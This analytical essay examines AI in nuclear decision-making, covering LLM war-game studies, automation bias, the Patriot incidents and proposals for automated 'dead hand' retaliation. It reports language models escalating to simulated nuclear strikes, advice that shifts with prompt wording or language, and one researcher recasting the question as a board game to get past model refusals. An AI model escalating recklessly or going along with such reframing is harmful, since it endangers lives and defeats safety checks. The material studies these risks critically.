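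| Task | Use in nuclear planning | Use in conventional operations |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence and other data | Officials confirm it in general terms | Documented |
| Finding moving targets and checking whether a strike destroyed them | Conjecture | Documented in the 2026 Iran war |
| Estimating damage and deaths | Part of the president's briefing, but the role of AI is not public | Not clear from public accounts |
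| Predicting the enemy's reply | Conjecture, apart from research simulations | Mostly research and war games |
| Ranking options for a national leader | Conjecture | Conjecture |

China's published plans give little sign of the last three uses. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. None concerned nuclear decisions, though a secret programme would presumably not have appeared among them.

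### What language models do in simulated crises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. They can summarise reports, propose options and argue for one of them, so they are obvious candidates for a planning staff's work. Researchers can also test them in invented crises without access to secret information.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

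The best-known result drew newspaper reports in February 2026 that AI had chosen nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

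On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides chose at the same time from a list of thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action in words, but not the number Payne had given it. A single nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities scored 1,000.

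### What the 95% counts

Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games (20 of 21) and defines it as any action that scored 450 or more. The exception appears to be a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Elsewhere the paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made some kind of nuclear signal. That is a much weaker criterion, though both figures can be true.

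Some actions above the line involve no explosion. Threatening to destroy cities scored 850 and a final warning scored 950, so a model that only made threats could count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne notes three cases in which such threats came before any nuclear use. If those were the only cases, at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, included a simulated nuclear explosion.

The 95% is also a share of games, not decisions, and one action at or above the line by either side was enough to include a game. If each model's part in a game is counted separately, a model crossed the line in 32 of 42 cases, or 76%. A rough calculation from Payne's other figures suggests that only 5% to 11% of the roughly 658 individual choices were at or above the line.

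All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the highest level. The rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further than the model chose.

The game's rules and instructions encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side with the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scoring counted territory and military losses but not civilian deaths. In one scenario, each model was told that the enemy was about to attack and that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". In another, the side that held more ground after fifteen turns would receive an entire mineral concession.

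These rules also help explain a result that Payne finds puzzling. Eight of the thirty actions conceded something to the enemy, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action that models chose was returning to the starting positions, in about 7% of cases. The game didn't reward saving lives, whereas a real leader might accept a small concession to save millions of people.

The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But launch on warning would give any adviser only minutes, and a model that passed its safety tests when it had more time might behave differently under that deadline.

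### The same model in other tests

Two studies from August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, and comparing them shows how much the design matters.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a real nuclear-armed state, with no points to win, and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

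In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested language models in a game that made launching a nuclear strike as attractive as possible. The model advised a nuclear-armed state facing an enemy without nuclear weapons. Launching won the game at once, and nobody could retaliate. The instructions didn't mention civilians or moral questions. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

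| Test of GPT-5.2 | What the set-up rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, over as many as 40 turns | Crossed the 450 line in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Territory, with certain defeat for the side behind at the end | Crossed the 450 line in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Winning, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |

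These percentages measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the studies. It does show that the same model can look either cautious or reckless. None of the figures estimates how often a language model would advise a real president to launch.

The inconsistency of the answers matters more for anyone who might use such a tool. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A model that gave its usual answer about 85% of the time would produce roughly that level of agreement, since 0.85 to the fifth power is about 0.44. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. A military could reduce the randomness, but the model would then repeat one answer that was no more likely to be right.

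Small changes in the request also changed the advice. When Touchent's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. Switching to Japanese would not work for every model, since five of the nine launched in most runs in either language.

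Newer models still show this sensitivity. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a scenario about a dispute over Greenland that included no nuclear options. All eight escalated more when the scenario stressed American coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

Critics point out that governments don't work this way. AI Frontiers objects that such studies assume a leader who either hands the decision to an AI or follows its advice. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi adds that in war games with human players, some players "just like to pretend to use nukes", and designers sometimes need nuclear use to happen, for example to study how to stop a war afterwards.

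These are good reasons not to treat the 95% as a forecast, but they do less to answer the worry about wording. In a crisis, a staff officer would type the request in a hurry, and a phrase such as "the survival of the nation is at stake" could affect the recommendation. A leader who saw only one recommendation couldn't know that a second run or a calmer request would have produced a different one. Staff could ask the question many times in different words and show the leader how much the answers differed. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating runs and randomizing the order of options when testing models, and the same precautions would make sense when staff use the models.

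### Would a person notice bad advice?

A human decision-maker is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, but automation bias can lead him to accept them unchecked. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that nuclear operators could make either error even when the system works as intended.

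Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the first and second answers to see who followed the advice and when.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that makes officials comfortable with a tool might therefore move them from mild distrust to trusting it too readily. But the participants were members of the public doing a simple task with nothing at stake. A general who has spent thirty years questioning intelligence reports may be harder to persuade, or more willing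 to trust a system his own service has approved.

Trained soldiers operating the American Patriot air-defence system accidentally shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system tracks and classifies incoming objects and can fire at them automatically, while its crew watches and can intervene. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

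In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was coming for them. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not reach them, probably because of a fault on board the aircraft. Their main communications equipment had not yet arrived in the region, so they had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery.

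The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal. In Iraq the enemy fired few missiles, while friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone.

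The Patriot crews could stop the machine, but they lacked the time and information to judge well when to do so. A president choosing among nuclear options would have more time and far more people to consult, but much less practice and no experience of how often the system is wrong in a real nuclear crisis.

### Telling real control from nominal control

A leader's control over a decision depends on what he could do if he disagreed with the machine. He needs enough time to check at least one claim that matters. If checking a claim takes three minutes, a leader with seven minutes can check two, but a leader with two minutes has to accept or reject the option without checking any.

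The leader also needs information that the machine has not already shaped. Five advisers are no better than one if they have all read the same AI-written summary. Independent information could come from an analyst who works from the raw reports, or from a second team that writes its own options before seeing the software's.

People must be able to use their authority to refuse in practice, not only hold it on paper. A president has this authority by law, but small procedural rules can effectively take it away from officers lower down. If accepting the machine's assessment takes one button press, while rejecting it requires writing an explanation and waking a superior, most analysts will accept it on a busy night.

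Finally, nothing should launch if the leader does nothing. A leader who is confused, asleep or unconvinced then causes only a delay, which a state with a secure second strike can survive. If silence counts as consent, the leader has to object before time runs out to prevent a launch.

| Test | Patriot crew, 2003 | President today, missiles in flight | President with AI-written options and several days |
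|---|---|---|---|
| Time to disagree | About a minute | Seven minutes at most on Blair's timetable | Enough |
| Independent source | Hard to reach | Advisers, if they join the call in time | Possible, if some staff work without the software |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result of doing nothing | In automatic mode, the battery fires | No launch | No launch |

Even without AI, today's president struggles with the first two tests, though he passes the last two. The default of not launching is also weaker than it looks if he believes he will lose his silo missiles by waiting. Software could help him by answering his questions about an option in plain language, or by showing him the strongest reason to doubt the intelligence, faster than an aide could. It could also make his position worse by giving him more options than he can compare in the same time.

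Saltini and Pan would replace the promise to keep a human in the loop with a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental launch, for example one in ten million a year. Engineers would estimate the chance that each safeguard fails and multiply the estimates. Suppose that once in ten years an AI summary includes a serious threat that doesn't exist, other systems fail to correct the error one time in 100, and the people who check the summary miss it one time in 100. The error would then get past every safeguard about once in 100,000 years. If haste made those people miss it half the time, it would get through about once in 2,000 years.

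In both cases the official procedure is the same, because a person reviews the summary and approves it. But the person makes the system a hundred times safer in the first case and only twice as safe in the second. Measuring how much safer the person makes the system is a more useful way to describe nominal control than asking whether a human is present. Even the safer system would fail to meet the limit Saltini and Pan suggest unless later safeguards, such as the leader's reluctance to launch, stopped at least 99% of the invented threats that got through.

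The weak part of the method is its estimate of human error, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational factors are hard to quantify. A military could estimate the error rate in exercises by giving officers AI-written briefings, some with a false casualty estimate or a missing option, and recording how many of these mistakes they caught in ten minutes and in ten hours. Officers who expect planted errors will look harder than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many they would catch in ordinary work. If they still missed half the errors in ten minutes, the state would know that its human check was worth little at that speed.

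### Can control disappear without a decision to remove it?

Many writers think the leader's choice is the step most likely to lose human judgement by accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the timeline so much that people need AI to keep up. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out creative solutions. He presents this as a danger and does not claim that it is happening.

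AI Frontiers makes the best case that leaders would still decide. It argues that political leaders are usually confident, and that it is implausible they would follow a machine against their own judgement on the most important decision of their lives. Voters would object too, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. Vaddi argues in ChinaTalk that nuclear use is a political decision, and that if it were only a matter of calculation, governments could have fed the war plan into a computer long ago.

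This is convincing about a leader who has already formed a view. But software could shape his briefing, as Shanahan fears, before he has formed one. He might confidently reject the recommended option and still accept the software's estimate of how the enemy would respond.

AI Frontiers notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals came up in the frantic early days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to talk themselves out of them. A program that can list options in seconds will often supply the first ideas. People can still discard those ideas in a crisis that lasts two weeks, but probably not in one that lasts fifteen minutes.

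In that shortest case, though, AI might change less than its critics fear, because the president already has little control. The planners who wrote his book of options could argue about each one for months. Options generated on the spot would fit the situation better, but nobody would have examined them. A sensible rule would let software draft new options in peacetime, when people can test them, and forbid it from adding any during an alarm. Kimball wants to go further and keep AI out of nuclear target selection altogether.

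In a slower crisis, staff have time to ask software for more plans, forecasts and summaries, so planning staff are the people most likely to lose their jobs to machines at this stage. There is also time to check the software's work, so the leader can keep real control if he keeps enough people who can check it. STRATCOM's statement to Congress mentions a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce. This could strengthen the briefing if analysts use AI to find more evidence, but if it means fewer analysts, it removes the independent source on which the leader's control depends.

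Probably nobody will decide that the president should stop judging for himself, so the claim that this step could lose its people without a decision to remove them is partly right. But somebody will decide to buy each tool, cut each post and expect each briefing sooner, and those decisions leave records in budgets, contracts and staffing tables that a legislature can examine. They get harder to reverse with time, because planners who have only edited the software's options may not know how to write their own. A state that wants an independent check would have to keep a small team in practice before it needs one.

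## Would a leader let a machine order the launch?

A leader who chooses from a list of options drafted by software still decides during the crisis. With automated retaliation, the leader would decide in advance and a machine would give the order.

### The American case for a dead hand

The best-known proposal comes from two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They divide the American process into detecting an attack, deciding on a response and directing the forces, and they argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving too few minutes for all three. They propose that the president approve responses to different kinds of attack in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and send the order. They say this goes well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would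 determine the response".

Lowther and McGiffin also describe three other options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as it did and might prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin find drawbacks in all of these and in their own idea, and write that America's choice among them is "not our primary concern".

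Most readers remembered only the plan's use of a machine. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarized the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had attacked a straw man, and explained that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected communications system.

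Five years after the first article, the two men set out a more careful design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after his election, a president would work through a set of attack scenarios with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and, during the emergency conference, show the president which of his earlier choices best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the president's chosen response itself. The president would switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so.

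The manual mode would fix a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face this decision without ever having practiced it. Thinking it through in a quiet week, with time to ask questions, is plainly better. But he could do that in a few free afternoons, without a machine that can launch.

### Do the premises hold?

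The claim about shrinking time rests partly on a RAND engineer's remark, which Lowther and McGiffin quote, that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes, so the figure applies to a launch from near the American coast, not from Russia. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the proposal, notes that Washington already faced this danger in the Cold War, when potentially dozens of submarines could have fired cruise missiles at it. Another weapon on the list, Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo, could destroy a port but could not get near the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska.

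Stealthy cruise missiles are also on the list, but a faster decision doesn't help if the sensors miss them. A machine could then respond only after the first explosions, when it would be needed because the leaders were dead rather than because they had too little time to decide.

The worry about the command system is better founded. Lowther fears that both the peacetime network and the smaller backup meant to survive an attack could fail before the president gives an order. But Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for decapitation, and that removing people entirely would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

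Even if Lowther is right about the network, a machine would need data from the same sensors and send its order over the same links, so an attack that cut off the president might also cut off the machine. A state that made its sensors and links robust enough for the machine to rely on would also have solved much of the problem for people. The machine would then matter only if the network survived but everyone entitled to give the order was dead or out of reach.

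O'Brien lists cheaper remedies for that case, such as mobile command posts or an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Another is to send submarines to sea with a letter of last resort. British prime ministers write such letters, and a submarine's commander opens the letter only if the government appears to be gone. The letter fixes the leader's decision in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin want, but a person judges whether it applies.

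Their last premise is that an adversary must never doubt that America will retaliate, but deterrence probably requires less certainty than that. An attacker who sees a 90% chance that surviving submarines will destroy his cities already has little reason to strike, and raising the chance to 99% would change few decisions. Extra certainty matters more to a state with a small force and one command post, and the United States could come closer to that position if its submarines became easy to find. McGuire thinks it cannot count on hiding them over the next five to ten years, while Pranay Vaddi, in the same conversation, does not think such a change is close. A machine would be a poor remedy even then, because it could not fire missiles from submarines that the enemy had already sunk.

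### Choosing a response to an attack nobody has seen

In their later article, Lowther and McGiffin say their system avoids giving artificial intelligence the authority to decide. That is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode, because matching an attack to the "closest" scenario involves a decision.

Suppose a president has chosen a limited response to an attack with 10 warheads and an all-out response to an attack with 200. The sensors then count 60, and a program picks the response for whichever number is closer. If the program subtracts, 60 is closer to 10, because the gaps are 50 and 140. If it compares ratios, 60 is closer to 200, because 60 is six times 10 but 200 is about three times 60. Millions of lives could depend on the choice of method, which a programmer might make without anyone asking the president.

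The leader could reduce the gaps by approving more scenarios. But four possible attackers, three sizes of attack, four kinds of target and three political situations already make 144 combinations. At twenty minutes each, approving them all would take 48 hours.

More scenarios would not help with facts that emerge only during the crisis. The enemy's leader might telephone to say that a single missile was fired by mistake, or an ally might report that a rebel unit had seized a launcher. O'Brien adds that anyone trying to limit a nuclear war needs to know what has happened to their own forces and population, and an enemy would be attacking the satellites and networks that carry this information. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go. O'Brien replies that Go players can always see where the stones are, even when they don't know each other's intentions.

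### The choices inside any such system

Designers of an automated retaliation system must make a few choices that do not depend on the technology. In each, the option that makes retaliation more certain also makes a mistaken launch more likely.

| Design choice | Makes retaliation more certain | Makes a mistaken launch less likely |
|---|---|---|
| When the system is on | Always | Only after the leader switches it on |
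| What triggers it | Sensor warning of missiles | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders |
| How far sources must agree | Any one is enough | All must agree |
| What it sends out | A launch order to the weapons | Launch authority to an officer |
| Whether anyone can stop it | No | Yes, during a set delay |

The American proposal has to use sensor warning as its trigger, because it is meant to launch before the warheads land. If a system waits for explosions instead, its designers must decide how many. A single explosion could be an accident or the work of terrorists, but if the system waits for ten, an attacker might destroy the command centre with three. The choice of trigger also affects how easily an outsider could set the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a government or a group might hack a launch system to start a war between two of its enemies. Faking a computer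 warning that missiles are on the way would probably be easier than faking light, tremors and radiation at many separate sites.

Lowther and McGiffin want several algorithms of different designs to agree before data moves forward. Suppose there are three with independent errors, and each wrongly reports an attack in one out of 100 ambiguous events. All three will be wrong together only once in a million such events. But if each recognises 95% of real attacks, all three will agree on only about 86% of them, and the system will refer the other 14% to a person. That is a sensible precaution in manual mode, but in automatic mode the person may be dead or have two minutes left, which is the situation the system was supposed to deal with. The errors may also not be independent, since all three algorithms would use the same sensors.

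Passing authority to an officer, as Perimeter did, makes retaliation less certain because he may refuse. Suppose he would refuse one in five genuine orders and nine in ten mistaken ones. The chance of retaliation falls from nearly 100% to 80%, while mistaken launches become ten times rarer. Few attackers would find a 20% chance of escaping retaliation attractive, so including the officer greatly improves safety while weakening deterrence only slightly. This holds only if he has some information of his own. An officer in a sealed bunker who sees only the machine's output would probably refuse genuine and mistaken orders equally often.

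A stop command has two weaknesses. An enemy who stole it could switch off the country's retaliation and then attack. The command may also fail to arrive. If the system treats silence from the capital as evidence that the leaders are dead, a broken cable or a cyberattack could start the countdown while they are still alive, and the stop command would have to travel over the links that had just failed. A separate channel used only for stopping would help, as would a longer delay before launch, but each extra hour gives an attacker more time to find and destroy the system.

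### The case that no leader would agree

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that no government is ever likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It reasons that leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice against it, so they are even less likely to let one decide for them. The essay says Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed in 2024 that people should keep control because neither would have considered anything else. China builds the principle into its command structure by giving launch authority only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, takes a similar view in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. He expects that if leaders refuse to hand over any decision to a computer, it will be this one.

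Ford himself names Perimeter as the counterexample. It is only a partial counterexample if officers in the bunker kept the final say, but even then Soviet leaders let a machine determine when the power to launch would pass from them.

A bigger difficulty for the argument is that automated retaliation need not take any power from a living leader. He can keep full control while he is alive and in contact, with the machine taking over only afterwards, in place of his deputies. A leader who distrusts his deputies may well prefer the machine. Similarly, McGuire thinks Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their people to fire when ordered. China's rule could also make automation more attractive. If only one man can order a launch, an enemy has a strong reason to kill him, so he has a reason to want something that would act in his place. AI Frontiers is convincing about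 a machine that overrides the leader, but much less so about one that replaces his successor.

The essay points out that planners choose most nuclear targets long in advance, which explains why nobody is rushing to buy AI for nuclear war. But fixed targets also make automated retaliation easier to build, because the system needs only a signal to launch.

The essay also raises two technical objections that apply equally to warning systems, the lack of training data and the danger of deception. Lowther and McGiffin partly concede the first, accepting that a machine cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it can learn Go, and they prefer a narrow system with set tasks. Both objections are serious for a machine that has to recognise an attack from early warning and choose a response. A rule that releases authority after several explosions and an hour of silence needs no training data,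 although an enemy might still try to deceive its sensors.

Finally, AI Frontiers predicts a public outcry that would end the career of any elected leader who even proposed the idea. The reception of the 2019 article, which Lowther himself calls mostly critical, suggests that this is right if the proposal is debated openly. But for decades American presidents gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons without telling the public, and Soviet citizens had no say over Perimeter. Keeping an automatic system secret would avoid the outcry, but the system could not deter an enemy who didn't know about it. The plan calls for announcing the automatic mode to the enemy during a crisis, so an elected leader who followed it would also reveal it to voters.

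Known American priorities support the sceptics. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brings both risks and opportunities, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mention some work on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Lowther responds to such evidence by arguing that priorities change. He expects competition with Russia and China to push the United States into steps that its present leaders confidently rule out. So far, neither country has given the United States an obvious reason to let a machine order a launch.

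### What human error is good for

Lowther defends machines by arguing that critics expect perfection from them but not from people, who suffer from stress, bias and groupthink. He thinks the world has avoided nuclear mistakes because it relied on several layers of safeguards, and that a machine could be one more.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, starts from the same human failings and reaches the opposite conclusion in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival* 68.2, April-May 2026). The Russian-language news outlet RTVI has summarised the article at length. Orlando grants that a dead hand's main attraction is certainty, since the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. But he draws on early nuclear strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence also depends on time, communication and the chance to think again.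 He thinks doubt, fear and caution have helped keep deterrence stable by making people slower and less obedient.

Orlando's main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a 1983 satellite warning of five missiles as a malfunction. In Orlando's account, procedure required Petrov to pass the warning on, but he didn't because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A machine that followed the procedure would have passed on the false alarm.

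An engineer could program a system to do part of what Petrov did, such as treat a warning of only five missiles as suspect, and could also build in a delay, as Perimeter's designers did. But the five-missile rule would have been useless in November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed an enormous false attack and officers found the mistake by checking the sensors. People are valuable here because they can notice a reason for doubt that nobody wrote down beforehand. Orlando similarly says that AI systems handle new situations badly and have trouble recognising their own errors.

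The historical record is weaker support than it looks, because if an officer had mistakenly started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it. The cases available to study are therefore bound to be ones that ended well. Human error can also be dangerous, as when a frightened commander believes a false report. Orlando's view is most convincing for a state with a secure second strike, which can recover from wrongly holding back but not from a mistaken launch.

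Orlando wants governments to pursue a ban on machine launch decisions but doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance. He suggests that this uncertainty might deter attacks, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation is automatic and unrestrained by human conscience will be more careful. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains by seeming irrational. If he is right, leaders have one more reason to bluff about having such a machine instead of building it.

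### When it could happen

A leader is most likely to accept automated retaliation if he expects an attack on himself, has few weapons that would survive it, and trusts neither his deputies nor his communications. The case is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing. He can wait if his submarines are safe, or delegate to people if he trusts his deputies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz similarly expects states to be less inclined to use AI dangerously the more they trust their second strike.

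Such a leader would probably choose a simple trigger based on explosions and lost contact, with an officer as the final step if he could find one he trusted. The full American proposal, in which a machine reads the warning, selects a response and launches before impact, is much less likely. It relies most heavily on the technology, and it could launch while the president was still alive and in contact by telephone.

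A leader who has already used nuclear weapons may be more willing to let a machine order later strikes, especially if he does not expect to survive the next hour. McGuire insists that a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he suspects AI would make many decisions after that, potentially including some about further nuclear use. Delegating those later strikes would be dangerous, because the hours after a first limited strike may be the last chance to stop the war.

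A leader who did build such a system would have good reason to keep it switched off most of the time. Suppose the chance of a false trigger is one in 100,000 on an ordinary day and twenty times that on a day of crisis, when forces are moving and enemies are interfering with networks. Over ten years with one thirty-day crisis, a system that was always on would have about a 4.2% chance of a false trigger, compared with 0.6% for a system that was on only during the crisis. The second system would run for less than 1% of the time but still carry a seventh of the risk, because it would run on the days when a false trigger is most likely.

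Most leaders would probably keep the system off in peacetime and accept the risk of a surprise attack, as the Soviet leaders did, because an attack without a preceding crisis seems unlikely. A leader who expected to be killed without warning might leave it on permanently.

A leader could find the system harder to switch off than to switch on. If he has told the enemy that it is running, turning it off may look like backing down, and his generals can always say that some danger remains. If the system shut down after, say, 48 hours unless the leader renewed it, he would have to decide each time whether to keep it on. But an enemy who learned of this rule would know how long to wait, after killing the leader, for the system to shut down.

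## Could orders be passed on and carried out without crews?

A launch order has to reach the weapons whether a president or a machine gives it. On Blair's timetable, the Pentagon's war room takes about two minutes to write and send an American launch order, and missile crews take two more to check and execute it. A government might accept automating these steps more easily than automating retaliation, because its leader could still decide whether to launch.

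### What the crews can check

Authentication happens twice, first when the president identifies himself to the war room and again when the crews check the order. In each launch centre for the Minuteman silo missiles, two officers take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the codes in the message. Submarine crews follow a similar procedure, but their order also includes the combination to a safe holding a key they need to fire.

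The crews all work under the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all at once. A launch also normally requires a second crew in another centre. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two of them can launch all 50.

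These rules make it hard for a rogue officer to launch or for a reluctant one to stop a launch. If each of the five crews had a 20% chance of refusing an order, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than two would obey is only about 0.7%. The crews would probably stop the launch only if they shared a reason for doubt, such as news that the alarm was false.

Launch crews are unlikely to have a basis for judging an order, because the message contains no evidence that an attack is under way. The officer who takes the president's call can at least hear whether he sounds confused, but the crews have only the text. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

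A program could compare codes faster and with fewer mistakes than an officer. But a state that replaced its crews with such a program would lose the protection of the two-person rule, because a single flaw or hostile programmer could affect every silo at once.

### What American officers want from AI

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers discussing AI in nuclear communications. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the leader to the forces. He said a human operator could not do this because signals would go "in 100 different directions" and some paths might be compromised.

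Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance, help plan upgrades and spot trends in cyberattacks. Mishra and Reiner explain that such maintenance programs search old records for patterns that precede failures. Hruby and Miller add that a program could also repair networks. It could monitor each link's health, pick the best route at any moment and set up new routes when an attack destroys the old ones.

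The officers also stated limits. Neuman wanted a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupt data might go unnoticed. Rose called for thorough testing and oversight. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

Gebara's promise covers the decision but leaves open who or what passes it on. In TWZ's summary, the officers want people in "or at least on" the loop. Having people only on the loop would allow a machine to act unless somebody stopped it. STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, is stricter. It repeats the Nuclear Posture Review's promise of a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decision. A program that chose by itself how to route a launch order would seem to break that promise. Neuman's answer may be that a person checks the message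 while the program handles only the route.

### Does automatic routing remove a judgement?

Automatic routing mainly removes a delay. As long as someone at the receiving end checks the codes, a faulty routing program can lose or delay an order but cannot forge one. If Neuman is right that operators can't tell which paths are safe, an operator who had to approve each route would have control in name only anyway.

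The launch order itself, though, is so short that the war room can send it over every network at once, so looking for the best path may be a mistake. Suppose three networks each have an independent 70% chance of getting the order through. Sending it over all three gives a 97.3% chance that at least one copy arrives. A program that picked a single path with a 90% chance would do worse. If the program instead repaired a fourth network as good as the others, the chance would rise to 99.2%. Choosing a path matters more for bulky traffic, such as sensor data and video conferences, that would not fit on every link.

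Cyber defence involves more judgement. Hruby and Miller point out that automated defences, such as spam filters and programs that detect intruders, have protected other networks since at least 2005, and they think a modern nuclear network may need them. They also warn that a defensive program gives attackers another target, and that even a good one may miss an intruder who uses a previously unknown flaw.

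A defensive program can also do harm by reacting to an attack that isn't happening. If it mistakenly identifies a transmitter as taken over by an intruder and disconnects it, the submarines that depend on that transmitter stop receiving messages, and the leader may think an enemy has begun to cut him off. In a state with automated retaliation, the silence might even help start the countdown. It would be safer to let the program reroute traffic by itself but require a person's approval before it disconnects a command post or a weapon.

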